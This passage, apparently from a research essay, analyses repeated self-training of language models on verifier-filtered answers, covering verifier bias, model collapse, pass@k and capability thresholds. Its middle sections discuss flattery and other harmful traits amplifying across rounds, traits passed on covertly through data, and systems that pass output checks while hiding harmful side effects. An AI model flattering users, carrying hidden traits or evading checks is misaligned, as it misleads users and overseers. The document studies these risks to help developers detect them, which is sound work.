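The verifier in the running example passes 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so drafts that are 60 per cent right yield a training set that is 82 per cent right. Suppose the next model reproduces this mix exactly, so that it is right 82 per cent of the time and its wrong answers are the kinds the verifier passed.

The next round's result depends on why those wrong answers passed. If the verifier's errors are independent from round to round, it catches 70 per cent of the remaining wrong answers, and 93 per cent of the kept answers are right. But if it always passes the same 30 per cent of wrong answers, such as those that cite the Appenzell vote, every wrong answer left after the first round will pass again. Out of 10,000 new drafts, it then keeps all 1,818 wrong ones and 7,364 of the 8,182 right ones, so only 80 per cent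 of the kept answers are right.

| Verifier's errors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh each round | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| Same wrong answers always pass, right answers fail at random | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| Same wrong answers always pass, same right answers always fail | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the middle row, accuracy falls below the original 60 per cent by the twelfth round. Real verifiers probably make both fresh and repeated errors, so the benefit of a second round lies between these cases.

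Real models also do not reproduce the kept mix exactly. If fine-tuning moves the model only halfway towards it, the model still makes some mistakes that the verifier can catch, and its accuracy can keep rising for a while after the kept answers stop improving. In the middle case, accuracy rises from 60 to 71 per cent and then to 76 per cent, while the purity of the kept answers slips from 82 to 81 per cent.

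In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are less noisy but more biased. If so, human errors are closer to the top row of the table and AI errors to the rows below it. An AI verifier might therefore do better than a human one over one round but still be the worse choice over five.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a similar result for linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients θ that relate inputs x to outputs y. Their verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts a generated data point if

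|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r sets how strict the verifier is, and σ_c allows for random noise in the data. Filtering makes the next estimate less variable but pulls it towards θ_c. In the short run, the lower variability can outweigh the pull. Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges on θ_c, whatever the true value. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges on.

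Suppose the true value of a single coefficient is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A model that starts at 14 improves until its error levels off at 1. A model that starts at 8 improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it continues towards 11. Developers who saw only the early rounds would see improvement in both cases.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. When a verifier filtered the images, the digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, they deteriorated badly. The verifier added information that the 500 images lacked, so harsimony and Gwern were both partly right. A filter can add new information, but a fixed filter eventually stops adding any.

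### Repeated rounds with known answers

A nearly exact verifier removes most of this problem, so tests with one show what else can limit the loop. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, trained Google's PaLM 2 models on their own solutions to competition maths problems and programming exercises. They kept a maths solution if its final answer was correct, and a program if it passed a set of tests. They called the method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates two steps. First the model's samples are reweighted by their reward r, which gives

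q(y | x) = r(x, y)·p(y | x) / Σ r(x, y′)·p(y′ | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and the sum runs over all possible solutions. Then a new model trains to match q. With a reward of 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, q is simply the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions taken out. Any solution the model would never write still has a probability of zero.

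If the new model matched q perfectly, it would solve every training problem that the old one could ever solve, and a second round would change nothing. More rounds help in practice because each one samples a limited number of answers and the model learns imperfectly from them. If the model solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts, there is only a 28 per cent chance that 32 drafts will include a correct solution. If training on other problems raises its success rate to 5 per cent, that chance rises to 81 per cent in the next round.

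Singh and colleagues had models draft 32 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. The largest model solved 41.0 per cent of test problems after the second round and 41.9 per cent after the third. When they instead collected three times as many drafts in a single round, it solved 40.3 per cent. Running several rounds therefore did slightly better than generating more data in one, but they could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results varied.

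In programming, by contrast, most of the gain came in the first round. In the second, test scores fell while scores on the training exercises kept rising. The researchers suspect overfitting, because there were only 2,342 exercises. Even an exact verifier cannot prevent a model from learning solutions that fit the training questions too closely.

The maths training corrected some of the model's most common answers, rather than only making the model give them more often. With 64 drafts per problem, the majority answer was right 44.0 per cent of the time before training and 48.8 per cent after it. Training could correct these answers because drafts were checked against known answers rather than against the model's own majority. Singh and colleagues also found that the trained model was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in k drafts (pass@k) for every k they tested, usually with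 the largest advantage at a single draft.

Each round started from the base model. Continuing from the previous round's model gave similar scores on the programming exercises but substantially worse ones on a different programming test, which is another reason to restart each time.

### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and training raises this to 30 per cent on 60 of them but reduces it to zero on the other 40. The expected number of problems solved at least once rises from 34 to 57 with eight attempts at each problem, but falls from 96 to 60 with 64 attempts.

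In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) observed a milder version of this. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 received two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as a name or date, and had to write a short program that made the same change to other text. An interpreter ran each program and checked the output exactly. The model trained only on its own programs that also worked on examples it had not seen, so no stronger model could supply the answers.

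| Tasks and drafts | Starting model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, 8 drafts | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier tasks, 64 drafts | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks, 8 drafts | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder tasks, 64 drafts | 57.5% | 52.5% |

With 64 drafts, the starting model scored higher than the trained model in all four of Strozzi's training runs, on both sets of tasks. With eight drafts, the average gain from training shrank between the first round and the second, from 7.2 points to 1.9 on the easier tasks and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. Strozzi concludes that training made the model better at expressing abilities it already had, but added no new ones.

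When a model loses rare solutions, the next round has fewer solutions to select from. The training data did not show this loss. The average number of different working programs per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1, even as the trained model's results with 64 drafts got worse.

Strozzi also found programs that fitted the visible examples but were wrong, which closely resemble false answers with real quotations. With 64 drafts, the starting model wrote a program that fitted both visible examples for 79 per cent of the easier tasks, but one that worked more generally for only 68 per cent. For the 11 per cent of tasks that make up the difference, none of the programs that fitted the examples worked more generally, so better selection could not have helped.

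The study used one small model for two rounds in one narrow domain. Its verifier rewarded only correct programs that the model already wrote, and nothing encouraged the model to explore. Strozzi discusses a counterexample, ProRL, where much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks raised pass@k across the whole range of k and the trained model solved problems the base model never solved. Strozzi doubts some such evidence, because a base model may score zero only because it had too few attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem fails 64 times in a row more than half the time. But the rise across the whole range of k is harder to explain this way.

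Singh and colleagues' maths results also differ from Strozzi's. Singh's model was much larger and had thousands of human-written problems with known answers, and the team may not have tested enough drafts for the base model to overtake the trained one. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered. Neither gave the model a search tool, which could add solutions missing from the starting model's drafts.

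### Model collapse

Losing rare answers is also central to model collapse, the decline in quality and variety when models train repeatedly on their own output. Rare facts and styles tend to disappear first. According to Yi and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated training on unfiltered output shifts a model's distribution and narrows the range of its output.

Rare facts can disappear over repeated rounds by chance alone. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts written by the previous one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of those texts mentions the fact. If none does, the next model never learns it, and neither do its successors. If the developers keep the original human-written texts in every training set, each new model can still learn the fact.

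Lambert calls collapse an "outdated worry" and attributes it mostly to loops in which a single model trains on its own unfiltered output. Developers can avoid it by adding human-written data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that accumulating real and generated data, instead of replacing the old data each round, keeps errors from growing without limit. However, Yi and colleagues also cite research in which even a small proportion of generated data reduced performance.

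The training loop for a search-using model has two of these protections, since it filters the model's answers and retrieves text that people wrote, but both can weaken. A filter that favours easy questions and familiar wording makes rare material disappear faster than it would by chance. As more AI-written text appears online, the model may also retrieve its own earlier mistakes from other websites, where they look like independent confirmation. Developers can reduce this risk by giving more weight to sources from before the loop began, although those sources don't cover recent events.

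### Whether unwanted traits grow

Behaviour, as well as accuracy, can change over repeated rounds. A model that slightly flatters its users might train on its own flattering answers and flatter them more each time. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice, such as telling someone to put an entire work bonus into one start-up. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

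Roe and colleagues gave a model a trait by fine-tuning it on examples, had it answer questions about everyday problems, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. They then repeated the process with the new model. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

Traits mostly stayed the same or faded, and the rare cases of growth were sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers created the trait with 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth cycle when they used 26. They also repeated one successful run ten times, changing only the random choices, and none of the repeats reproduced the growth. When models trained on free-form documents instead of replies, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. Growth also tended to make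 the text incoherent, and one very optimistic model wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

Preference training was the main exception. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to make the model prefer its latest answers to those of the original model, and continued training from the latest weights. Traits then grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Sentences became much shorter, but the answers often stayed fairly coherent, so this growth would be easier to miss. Restarting from the original model in each cycle mostly prevented the growth. In the one configuration where a trait still grew, it stopped growing after the second cycle.

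These results suggest that copying alone rarely strengthens a trait, but the training loop also selects which answers to copy. If the verifier passes flattering answers 1.2 times as often as others, and each new model reproduces the mix of answers that passed, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of 1.2 each round. A starting share of 10 per cent would grow to 22 per cent after five rounds and 41 per cent after ten. Restarting from the base model would not stop this, because the selected answers carry the trait into the next round.

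Reading a model's answers may not reveal every trait they pass on to the next model. Roe and colleagues cite Cloud and colleagues (2025) on "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through training data that never mentions it. A filter that removes openly flattering or hostile answers could therefore miss part of what the next model learns. Developers also need to test how the new model behaves, including on questions unrelated to its training data.

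The experiments by Roe and colleagues used small training sets, two families of models and only 12 test questions per trait, so they are weak evidence about training at the scale of a leading developer. If repeated copying can make a harmful trait fade, it may also make a good one fade if developers added it only at the start.

### Whether good intentions survive amplification

Christiano's inductive argument for iterated amplification depends on good behaviour lasting through many rounds. If the first, weak agent is trying to help, and each round adds capability without introducing harmful optimisation, then later agents should be trying to help too. Harmful optimisation here means searching for results that score well but that people would not want. The agent in training is never much more capable than the newest trusted agent, and the larger system of trusted agents can oversee it.

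One of Yudkowsky's objections in 2018 was that a system made of well-intentioned parts does not necessarily have good intentions itself. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying to Chinese messages. The system can order a meal in Chinese, but the person inside cannot make it order the food they like. Similarly, an agent that sees only a small sub-question may not realise that its answer serves a harmful purpose.

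Yudkowsky also doubted that such agents could divide up every important problem. He imagined copies of an agent that knows arithmetic and can learn algebra within a day, but forgets everything when the day ends. He could not see how any number of them would invent an advanced optimisation method based on calculus unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some smarter program, which their good intentions would not influence.

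Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can carry out a harmful process. His narrower claim was that bad intentions come from particular optimisation pressures, so developers might be able to improve a system without creating those pressures. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far people can break down intellectual work, and hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. The experiments with sub-questions described earlier show that breaking down a task often helps, but they used problems with known decompositions, which is not the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

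They also disagreed about copying errors. Yudkowsky argued that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but that every distillation step is inexact and it is unclear how quickly trustworthiness disappears as the copy gets worse. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the original intentions, and nothing restored them, they would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 rounds.

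Checking the output may not reveal the loss. In Yudkowsky's example, developers ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily confirm that it does, but it might also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. Similarly, a support check can confirm every claim in an account of a political dispute without detecting that the model left out everything that favoured one side.

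Christiano did not expect perfect imitation and did not want to rely on it. He hoped an imperfect copy would be less capable but just as well-intentioned, so that it would make mistakes without working against people. To catch cases where this hope failed, he proposed that a more capable overseer be able to examine the agent's reasoning as well as its output, and that developers search for situations in which the agent would behave especially badly. He described both as hard and said he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible.

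Roe and colleagues' results fit Christiano's view that trouble comes from optimisation pressure, since traits grew reliably only when training repeatedly pushed in one direction. But the loop described here applies such pressure, because a verifier rewards some answers over others in every round. The experiments also used small models whose answers people could easily judge, so they do not settle the dispute over Yudkowsky's concern about systems whose work their overseers could not fully understand.

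### Deciding when to stop

Most of these problems can develop while the verifier's scores are still rising, so developers need measurements that do not depend on the verifier.

| Measurement after each round | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out questions | Stops rising while training accuracy improves | Overfitting |
| pass@k with few and many drafts | Rises at 1 or 8 drafts but falls at 64 | Loss of rare right answers |
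| Average confidence | Rises faster than accuracy | Worsening calibration |
| Share of drafts that pass the verifier | Exceeds the share of right answers that pass | Wrong answers pass more easily than right ones |
| Citation audit by people | Accuracy falls while verifier scores rise | Mistakes that the verifier misses |
| Length, tone and attitude | Keeps changing in one direction | A trait that selection favours |

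A rising share of drafts that pass does not necessarily mean the model is improving. In the two-round example, the share rises from 66 to 79 per cent if the verifier makes fresh errors each time, but to 92 per cent if the same wrong answers always pass. Right answers pass only 90 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model could not reach 92 per cent, and wrong answers must be passing more often than right ones.

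Developers can estimate pass@k for several values of k from one set of drafts. If c of n drafts are right, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one right draft is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts from n. If 2 of 64 drafts are right, pass@8 is 24 per cent. Short factual answers need some care, because a model that guesses at random among 100 years has a 47 per cent chance of including the right one in 64 drafts. It is better to count a draft as right only if it also cites evidence for the answer.

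In the citation audit, people should check the whole cited page as well as the answer. They should see answers from different rounds mixed together and unlabelled, so that a gradual change in their standards isn't mistaken for a change in the model. An audit of 400 kept answers could not reliably detect the fall from 82 to 80 per cent in the two-round example, but it would easily show that accuracy had not risen to 93 per cent, the figure expected if the verifier's errors were fresh.

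Setting the stopping rule before the first round helps, because nobody has results to defend yet. Singh and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop training within each round. Developers can apply the same idea between rounds, for example by accepting a new model only if its held-out accuracy rises by more than the margin of error and neither pass@64 nor audited accuracy falls by more than its own margin. AlphaGo Zero used a similar test, in which a new network had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the old one. A network that was no better than the old one had only about a 2 per cent chance of passing.

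If audited accuracy stays level, developers could try one more round with new questions and documents, and stop if that does not help. If accuracy falls, they should return to the last accepted model and repair the verifier before training again. Answers that the verifier passed but the auditors rejected are especially useful for repairing it, because they show which mistakes it keeps missing.

Even a good rule can mislead developers who reuse the same held-out questions many times. If five rounds produce equally accurate models, the one that scores highest was probably lucky, and its score will overstate its accuracy. Developers should therefore keep a separate set of questions and use it only once, to test the model they finally choose.

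## How capable a model must be before the loop works

A model can be too weak for the loop because it writes too few correct drafts, because it cannot learn to give the better answer directly, or, if it also acts as the verifier, because it cannot tell correct drafts from wrong ones. Larger models usually do better on all three, but the size at which the loop begins to work has differed between experiments. In 2022, GPT-2 failed at a task that a 6-billion-parameter model learned. By 2025, a model with about 2 billion parameters was gaining far more than the 6-billion-parameter model had on the same kind of maths problem.

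### Estimates made before the experiments

People discussed training models on checked answers for years before most of these experiments, but apparently nobody said how large a model must be before training on retrieved, rejection-sampled answers would begin to work. *AMA on Truthful AI* (October 2021), a public question-and-answer thread with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans and their co-authors, gives no model size, and there was little evidence at the time on which to base one. When a participant asked why fine-tuning on truthful answers had generalised so poorly, one of the hosts replied that they knew of no experiment in training models to avoid falsehoods, and the participant admitted to having imagined the result.

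The nearest thing to a capability threshold is in the title of *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, which implies that 175 billion parameters were enough in 2020, but not that a smaller model would fail. The post assumed a person would write the prompts that split up the problem, and it covered only amplification, with no training afterwards.

*Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolated from GPT-3's published scores by fitting trends to 63 benchmark results, each measured at eight model sizes. The sizes spanned three orders of magnitude, and the post warns that extending the trends over many more would be dangerous. Even a correct forecast would not have settled how capable a model must be for the loop to work, because benchmark scores don't measure how well a model can check its own drafts.

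A more useful measure is how many drafts a person must read to find a good one. *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021) quotes Gwern's figures for poems written by OpenAI's models. The last column below assumes that drafts are independent and uses rates of one good poem in 300, 75 and 5 respectively.

| Model | Poems read for each good one | Chance of a good one in 8 drafts |
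|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | A few hundred | 3% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 50–100 | 10% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3–5 | 83% |

With a perfect verifier, the smallest model could still produce training data, but it would need about 300,000 drafts to get 1,000 good poems, compared with 5,000 for GPT-3. With an imperfect verifier, the smallest model's data would also be worse. If the verifier passes every good poem and 1 per cent of the bad ones, 96 per cent of the poems kept from GPT-3 are good, compared with 25 per cent of those from the smallest model.

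nostalgebraist objects that such ratios hide the kind of failure. A student who gets half of a maths test wrong may not know half of the methods, or may know all of them and slip at random. Language models, in nostalgebraist's experience, fail unpredictably even on things they often get right. This matters for the loop because extra drafts can fix random slips but not missing knowledge.

The same post argues that prompted scores understate what small models can do. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. When nostalgebraist asked GPT-2 models to continue a list of American presidents, the smaller ones often ranked the right name among their ten most likely guesses, but not first. If prompting does understate their ability, the first round of training may bring out ability a small model already has, as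 Gwern argued about translation, and a threshold estimated from prompted scores will be too high.

nostalgebraist originally thought that abilities almost always improve gradually with size, then added a correction. Preliminary results from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, included two tasks on which performance jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters, and two on which it rose smoothly. So a threshold may be sharp for one task and hardly visible for another.

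Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's developers at OpenAI, made the most concrete forecast in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He describes a text assistant for tasks that need no special expertise and take a person at most about ten minutes. In ordinary use, at most 0.1 per cent of its unhedged claims should be "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Nine out of ten AI researchers should also be unable to get it to produce one within ten messages.

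Hilton thought this would take a lot of work but no fundamental insights. He thought developers could reach it with "pre-trained models of the future", WebGPT's methods, adversarial training and some form of debate. He gave no parameter count for those models. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. In debate, models argue against each other so that a judge can spot flaws.

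The selection formula shows why better pretrained models matter so much. WebGPT's answers on TruthfulQA were true 75 per cent of the time, or 3 true answers for each false one. Reaching 99.9 per cent by selection alone would require 999 true answers for each false one, so the verifier would have to pass true answers at 333 times the rate of false ones. For a model whose answers are true 95 per cent of the time, that ratio falls to 53. These figures are only a rough guide, because TruthfulQA deliberately uses misleading questions and Hilton's target excludes falsehoods the model could not have avoided.

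A commenter on the post worried that developers would get good answers to more than 90 per cent of questions and then treat the rest as unimportant. The commenter thought the hard questions that remained contained nearly the whole problem of making an AI system do what people want. Hilton agreed that the value of the work could depend on not dismissing those questions.

### Starting from very few right answers

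In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues tested how little ability a model needs at the start, using GPT-J, EleutherAI's open 6-billion-parameter model. They showed it a few questions with written reasoning, then had it reason through thousands more. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that reached the known answers, with the hints removed, then repeated the process with the improved model.

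CommonsenseQA contains five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give only the answer | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the trained GPT-J nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 with about 30 times as many parameters, which scored 73.0 per cent. On the GSM8K maths problems, the loop started even though the model got only about one problem in 30 right, but after training it still got nine out of ten wrong. A model therefore needs much less capability to start the loop than to reach a useful level through it.

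GPT-J began with less than 1 per cent accuracy on two-digit sums. One round of training with hints raised this to 32 per cent. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. The loop did not work for GPT-2, even on arithmetic. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J has 6 billion, so these experiments suggest a threshold between those sizes for models of that period.

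Zelikman and colleagues state the condition more generally: the model has to do better than chance before the first round. They add that questions with few options cause trouble, because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck. If a model reasons soundly with probability s and otherwise guesses among m options, the share of kept reasoning that is sound is

s / (s + (1 − s)/m)

When s is 20 per cent, this gives 33 per cent for yes-or-no questions, 56 per cent for questions with five options and 99.6 per cent when a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The loop may therefore work for a model on questions that ask for a date, but not for the same model on yes-or-no questions.

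Small models later gained much more. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained models on their own reasoning, after discarding any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. The GSM8K score of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 rose from 41.9 to 57.6 per cent. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 82 per cent, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had scored before this training. The Llama model reached 91 per cent after it.

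Gemma's smallest version had less than half of GPT-J's parameters but began with more than ten times its accuracy. Its pretraining data may have included many similar maths problems, so better reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But high first-round accuracy helps start the loop whatever its cause.

### Learning from a larger model

STaR and *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* both checked the model's answers against known ones. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used no known answers, but its model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, was much larger. The researchers had PaLM answer each training question 32 times, then trained it on the reasoning that led to its most common answer. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 56.5 to 73.5 per cent with a single attempt, and from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent when its most common answer was used.

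They also trained smaller PaLM models on the large model's reasoning.

| PaLM student | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.0% | 33.4% |
| 62 billion parameters | 29.7% | 57.4% |

After training, the middle-sized model slightly outscored the untrained large one. A model can evidently learn from good examples well before it can produce enough of them itself. The smallest model was 5 per cent accurate, so its own majority answers would probably have been wrong on most questions. The students also learned to write out their working, which may be why this training succeeded on the kind of problem where Yu and colleagues' distillation to answers without working failed.

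DeepSeek compared the two routes directly in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and another on examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
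|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuned on examples from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Both versions reasoned well, so 32 billion parameters were enough for the model to improve from its own work. But learning from the stronger model worked much better and took far less computation. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. That student started from a version of Qwen specialised in maths, so its score is weak evidence of how well a model that size can do on other subjects.

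DeepSeek's researchers reported in a longer account of the project, published later in 2025, that early reinforcement learning with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models had not meaningfully improved their performance on AIME. As the answers grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves. Search agents with 7 billion and even 3 billion parameters have since learned from their own attempts, but on much easier questions.

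Developers often use the two routes one after the other. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers as a way to get started in a new domain, such as difficult physics problems. Developers then still have to generate and filter more data, with something like rejection sampling, and do extensive reinforcement learning. The stronger model's examples can make a small model capable enough to start the loop, with drafts of its own that are worth selecting from.

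How much a student gains also depends on the match between student, teacher and task. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* compares a teacher's token-by-token guidance with an ideal training signal. The guidance was much closer to the ideal on the student's wrong attempts than on its right ones, where it tended to be noisy. The best information to give the teacher depended on both the student's capacity and the task, so a distillation method tuned on a large model may not suit a small one.

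### How the ability to check grows with scale

When a model is its own verifier, it has to judge answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this across several families of open models in *Mind the Gap*. To find the generation-verification gap, they had each model write many answers, score them and keep the ones it rated highly. Since a strong model has less room to improve, they also used a relative gap:

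relative gap = (accuracy after selection − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

When selection raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 0.25, because selection removed a quarter of the errors. When it raises accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, the gap is only 5 points, but the relative gap is 0.5 because half of the errors are gone.

With some scoring methods, the relative gap on maths problems rose steadily with pretraining compute. For the smallest models, it was zero or negative with nearly every method, because they could solve some of the problems but could not recognise which of their answers were right. Such a model might still improve if its answers were checked against known ones, as in STaR, but it would gain nothing from selecting answers by its own judgement.

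Scale did not help on every task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, selection brought almost no improvement even for large models. Checking a date from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so the model is no better at checking such answers than at producing them. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one, only the largest models gained much.

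The result on factual questions counts against a closed-book loop, but with retrieval the verifier needs to read a passage well, not remember the fact. In Search Self-play, a 7-billion-parameter model improved substantially when it checked its invented questions against the evidence, and hardly at all without that check. Checking an answer against a passage probably takes a far smaller model than checking it from memory, though a verifier that relies on passages still misses false claims that its sources support.

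### Why parameter count is a poor unit

Song and colleagues found their trend in pretraining computation, not in parameters. A standard approximation for this is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, so the two measures have drifted apart.

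| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) | 6 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Gemma 2, smallest version (2024) | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 0.8 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

By this measure, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 used in several recent experiments exceeds GPT-3. A 2021 estimate of 100 billion parameters could therefore have been about right for models of that time but too high by a factor of 25 or more for current ones.

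Computation is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't account for the quality of the text or whether a model learned from a larger one, as the smallest Gemma 2 model did. Post-training matters too. In Search Self-play, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B began with nearly twice the accuracy of the base version, although both had the same number of parameters and pretraining.

Tools and extra drafts can also make up for a smaller model. By an estimate from WebGPT's reward scores, choosing among 64 drafts helped about as much as doubling the model's size eight times. Without any change to the model's weights, better search raises p and a separate reward model changes t and f. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models tend to judge their own answers better, but a small model can rely on the reward model's judgement instead.

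The task can change the threshold more than any of these factors. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because the rules of Go supplied an exact verifier. In Shin and colleagues' maze experiments, a network much smaller than a typical language model could extend its routes over many rounds if it was nearly always right about single rooms. A frontier language model could be below the threshold on an unsettled historical dispute if neither it nor its verifier can tell which account is better.

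### One useful round and repeated gains

Developers can use most of the experiments described so far to judge whether a first round is likely to help. The table lists those with separate results for later rounds, in order of size. The starting scores for Dr. Zero and EvolveSearch come from somewhat different setups, so their first-round gains are uncertain.

| Model | First round | Second round | Third round |
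|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero, 3 billion parameters | +3.4 points | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Strozzi's Qwen3, 4 billion (easier tasks, 8 drafts) | +7.2 | +1.9 | – |
| Dr. Zero, 7 billion | +6.2 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| EvolveSearch, 7 billion (familiar questions) | +23.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ReST meets ReAct, PaLM 2-L (size undisclosed) | +3.7 | +2.1 | – |

These experiments show no sign that larger models keep improving for longer. The larger Dr. Zero model gained more than the smaller one at first, then lost accuracy while the smaller one was still improving. Five experiments with different tasks and verifiers are weak evidence, but Song and colleagues found the same thing under more uniform conditions. When models trained repeatedly on answers they had selected themselves, the gap closed within two or three rounds regardless of model size, and their answers became less varied.

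The relative gap makes the difference easy to calculate. If selection would remove a share ρ of the errors and distillation retains a share r of that improvement, then

new error rate = old error rate × (1 − rρ)

A model that is right 60 per cent of the time, with ρ at 0.3 and r at 0.7, reaches 68 per cent after one round. If ρ stays at 0.3, the next two rounds bring it to 75 and then 80 per cent. If ρ instead halves after every round, because the remaining errors are the ones the verifier misses, the first round still brings the model to 68 per cent, but the next two bring it only to 72 and 73 per cent, and accuracy never reaches 75 per cent.

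For one useful round, the model needs some right drafts and a verifier that favours them. For repeated gains, ρ also has to stay up, which a larger model does not guarantee. In practice, keeping it up takes new questions, new documents or a verifier that improves along with the model, and even a weak model can have these.

### A readiness test

Developers can test whether a particular model is capable enough with a few hundred checked answers and one small round of the loop. They first collect about 400 questions that have known answers and resemble the ones they plan to train on, including hard ones. The model searches and writes eight drafts for each question. People check one randomly chosen draft per question against the known answer and the full cited page. The verifier then judges the same 400 drafts without seeing the known answers.

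The share of right drafts gives p, and the verifier's verdicts on right and wrong drafts give t and f. If the verifier only passes or fails each draft, its AUROC is (1 + t − f)/2. If it gives scores, developers should calculate AUROC from those, since a different threshold might work better. For n_r right and n_w wrong drafts, the approximate 95 per cent range for t/f runs from the measured ratio divided by e^(1.96s) to the ratio multiplied by it, where

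s = √((1 − t)/(n_r·t) + (1 − f)/(n_w·f))

All the results below are invented. Each model acts as its own verifier.

| Audit of 400 drafts (invented) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 100 | 260 |
| Right drafts that pass | 60 | 234 |
| Wrong drafts that pass | 150 of 300 | 28 of 140 |
| p | 25% | 65% |
| t and f | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.20 |
| t/f, with 95 per cent range | 1.2 (0.99 to 1.5) | 4.5 (3.2 to 6.3) |
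| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Kept drafts that are right | 29% | 89% |

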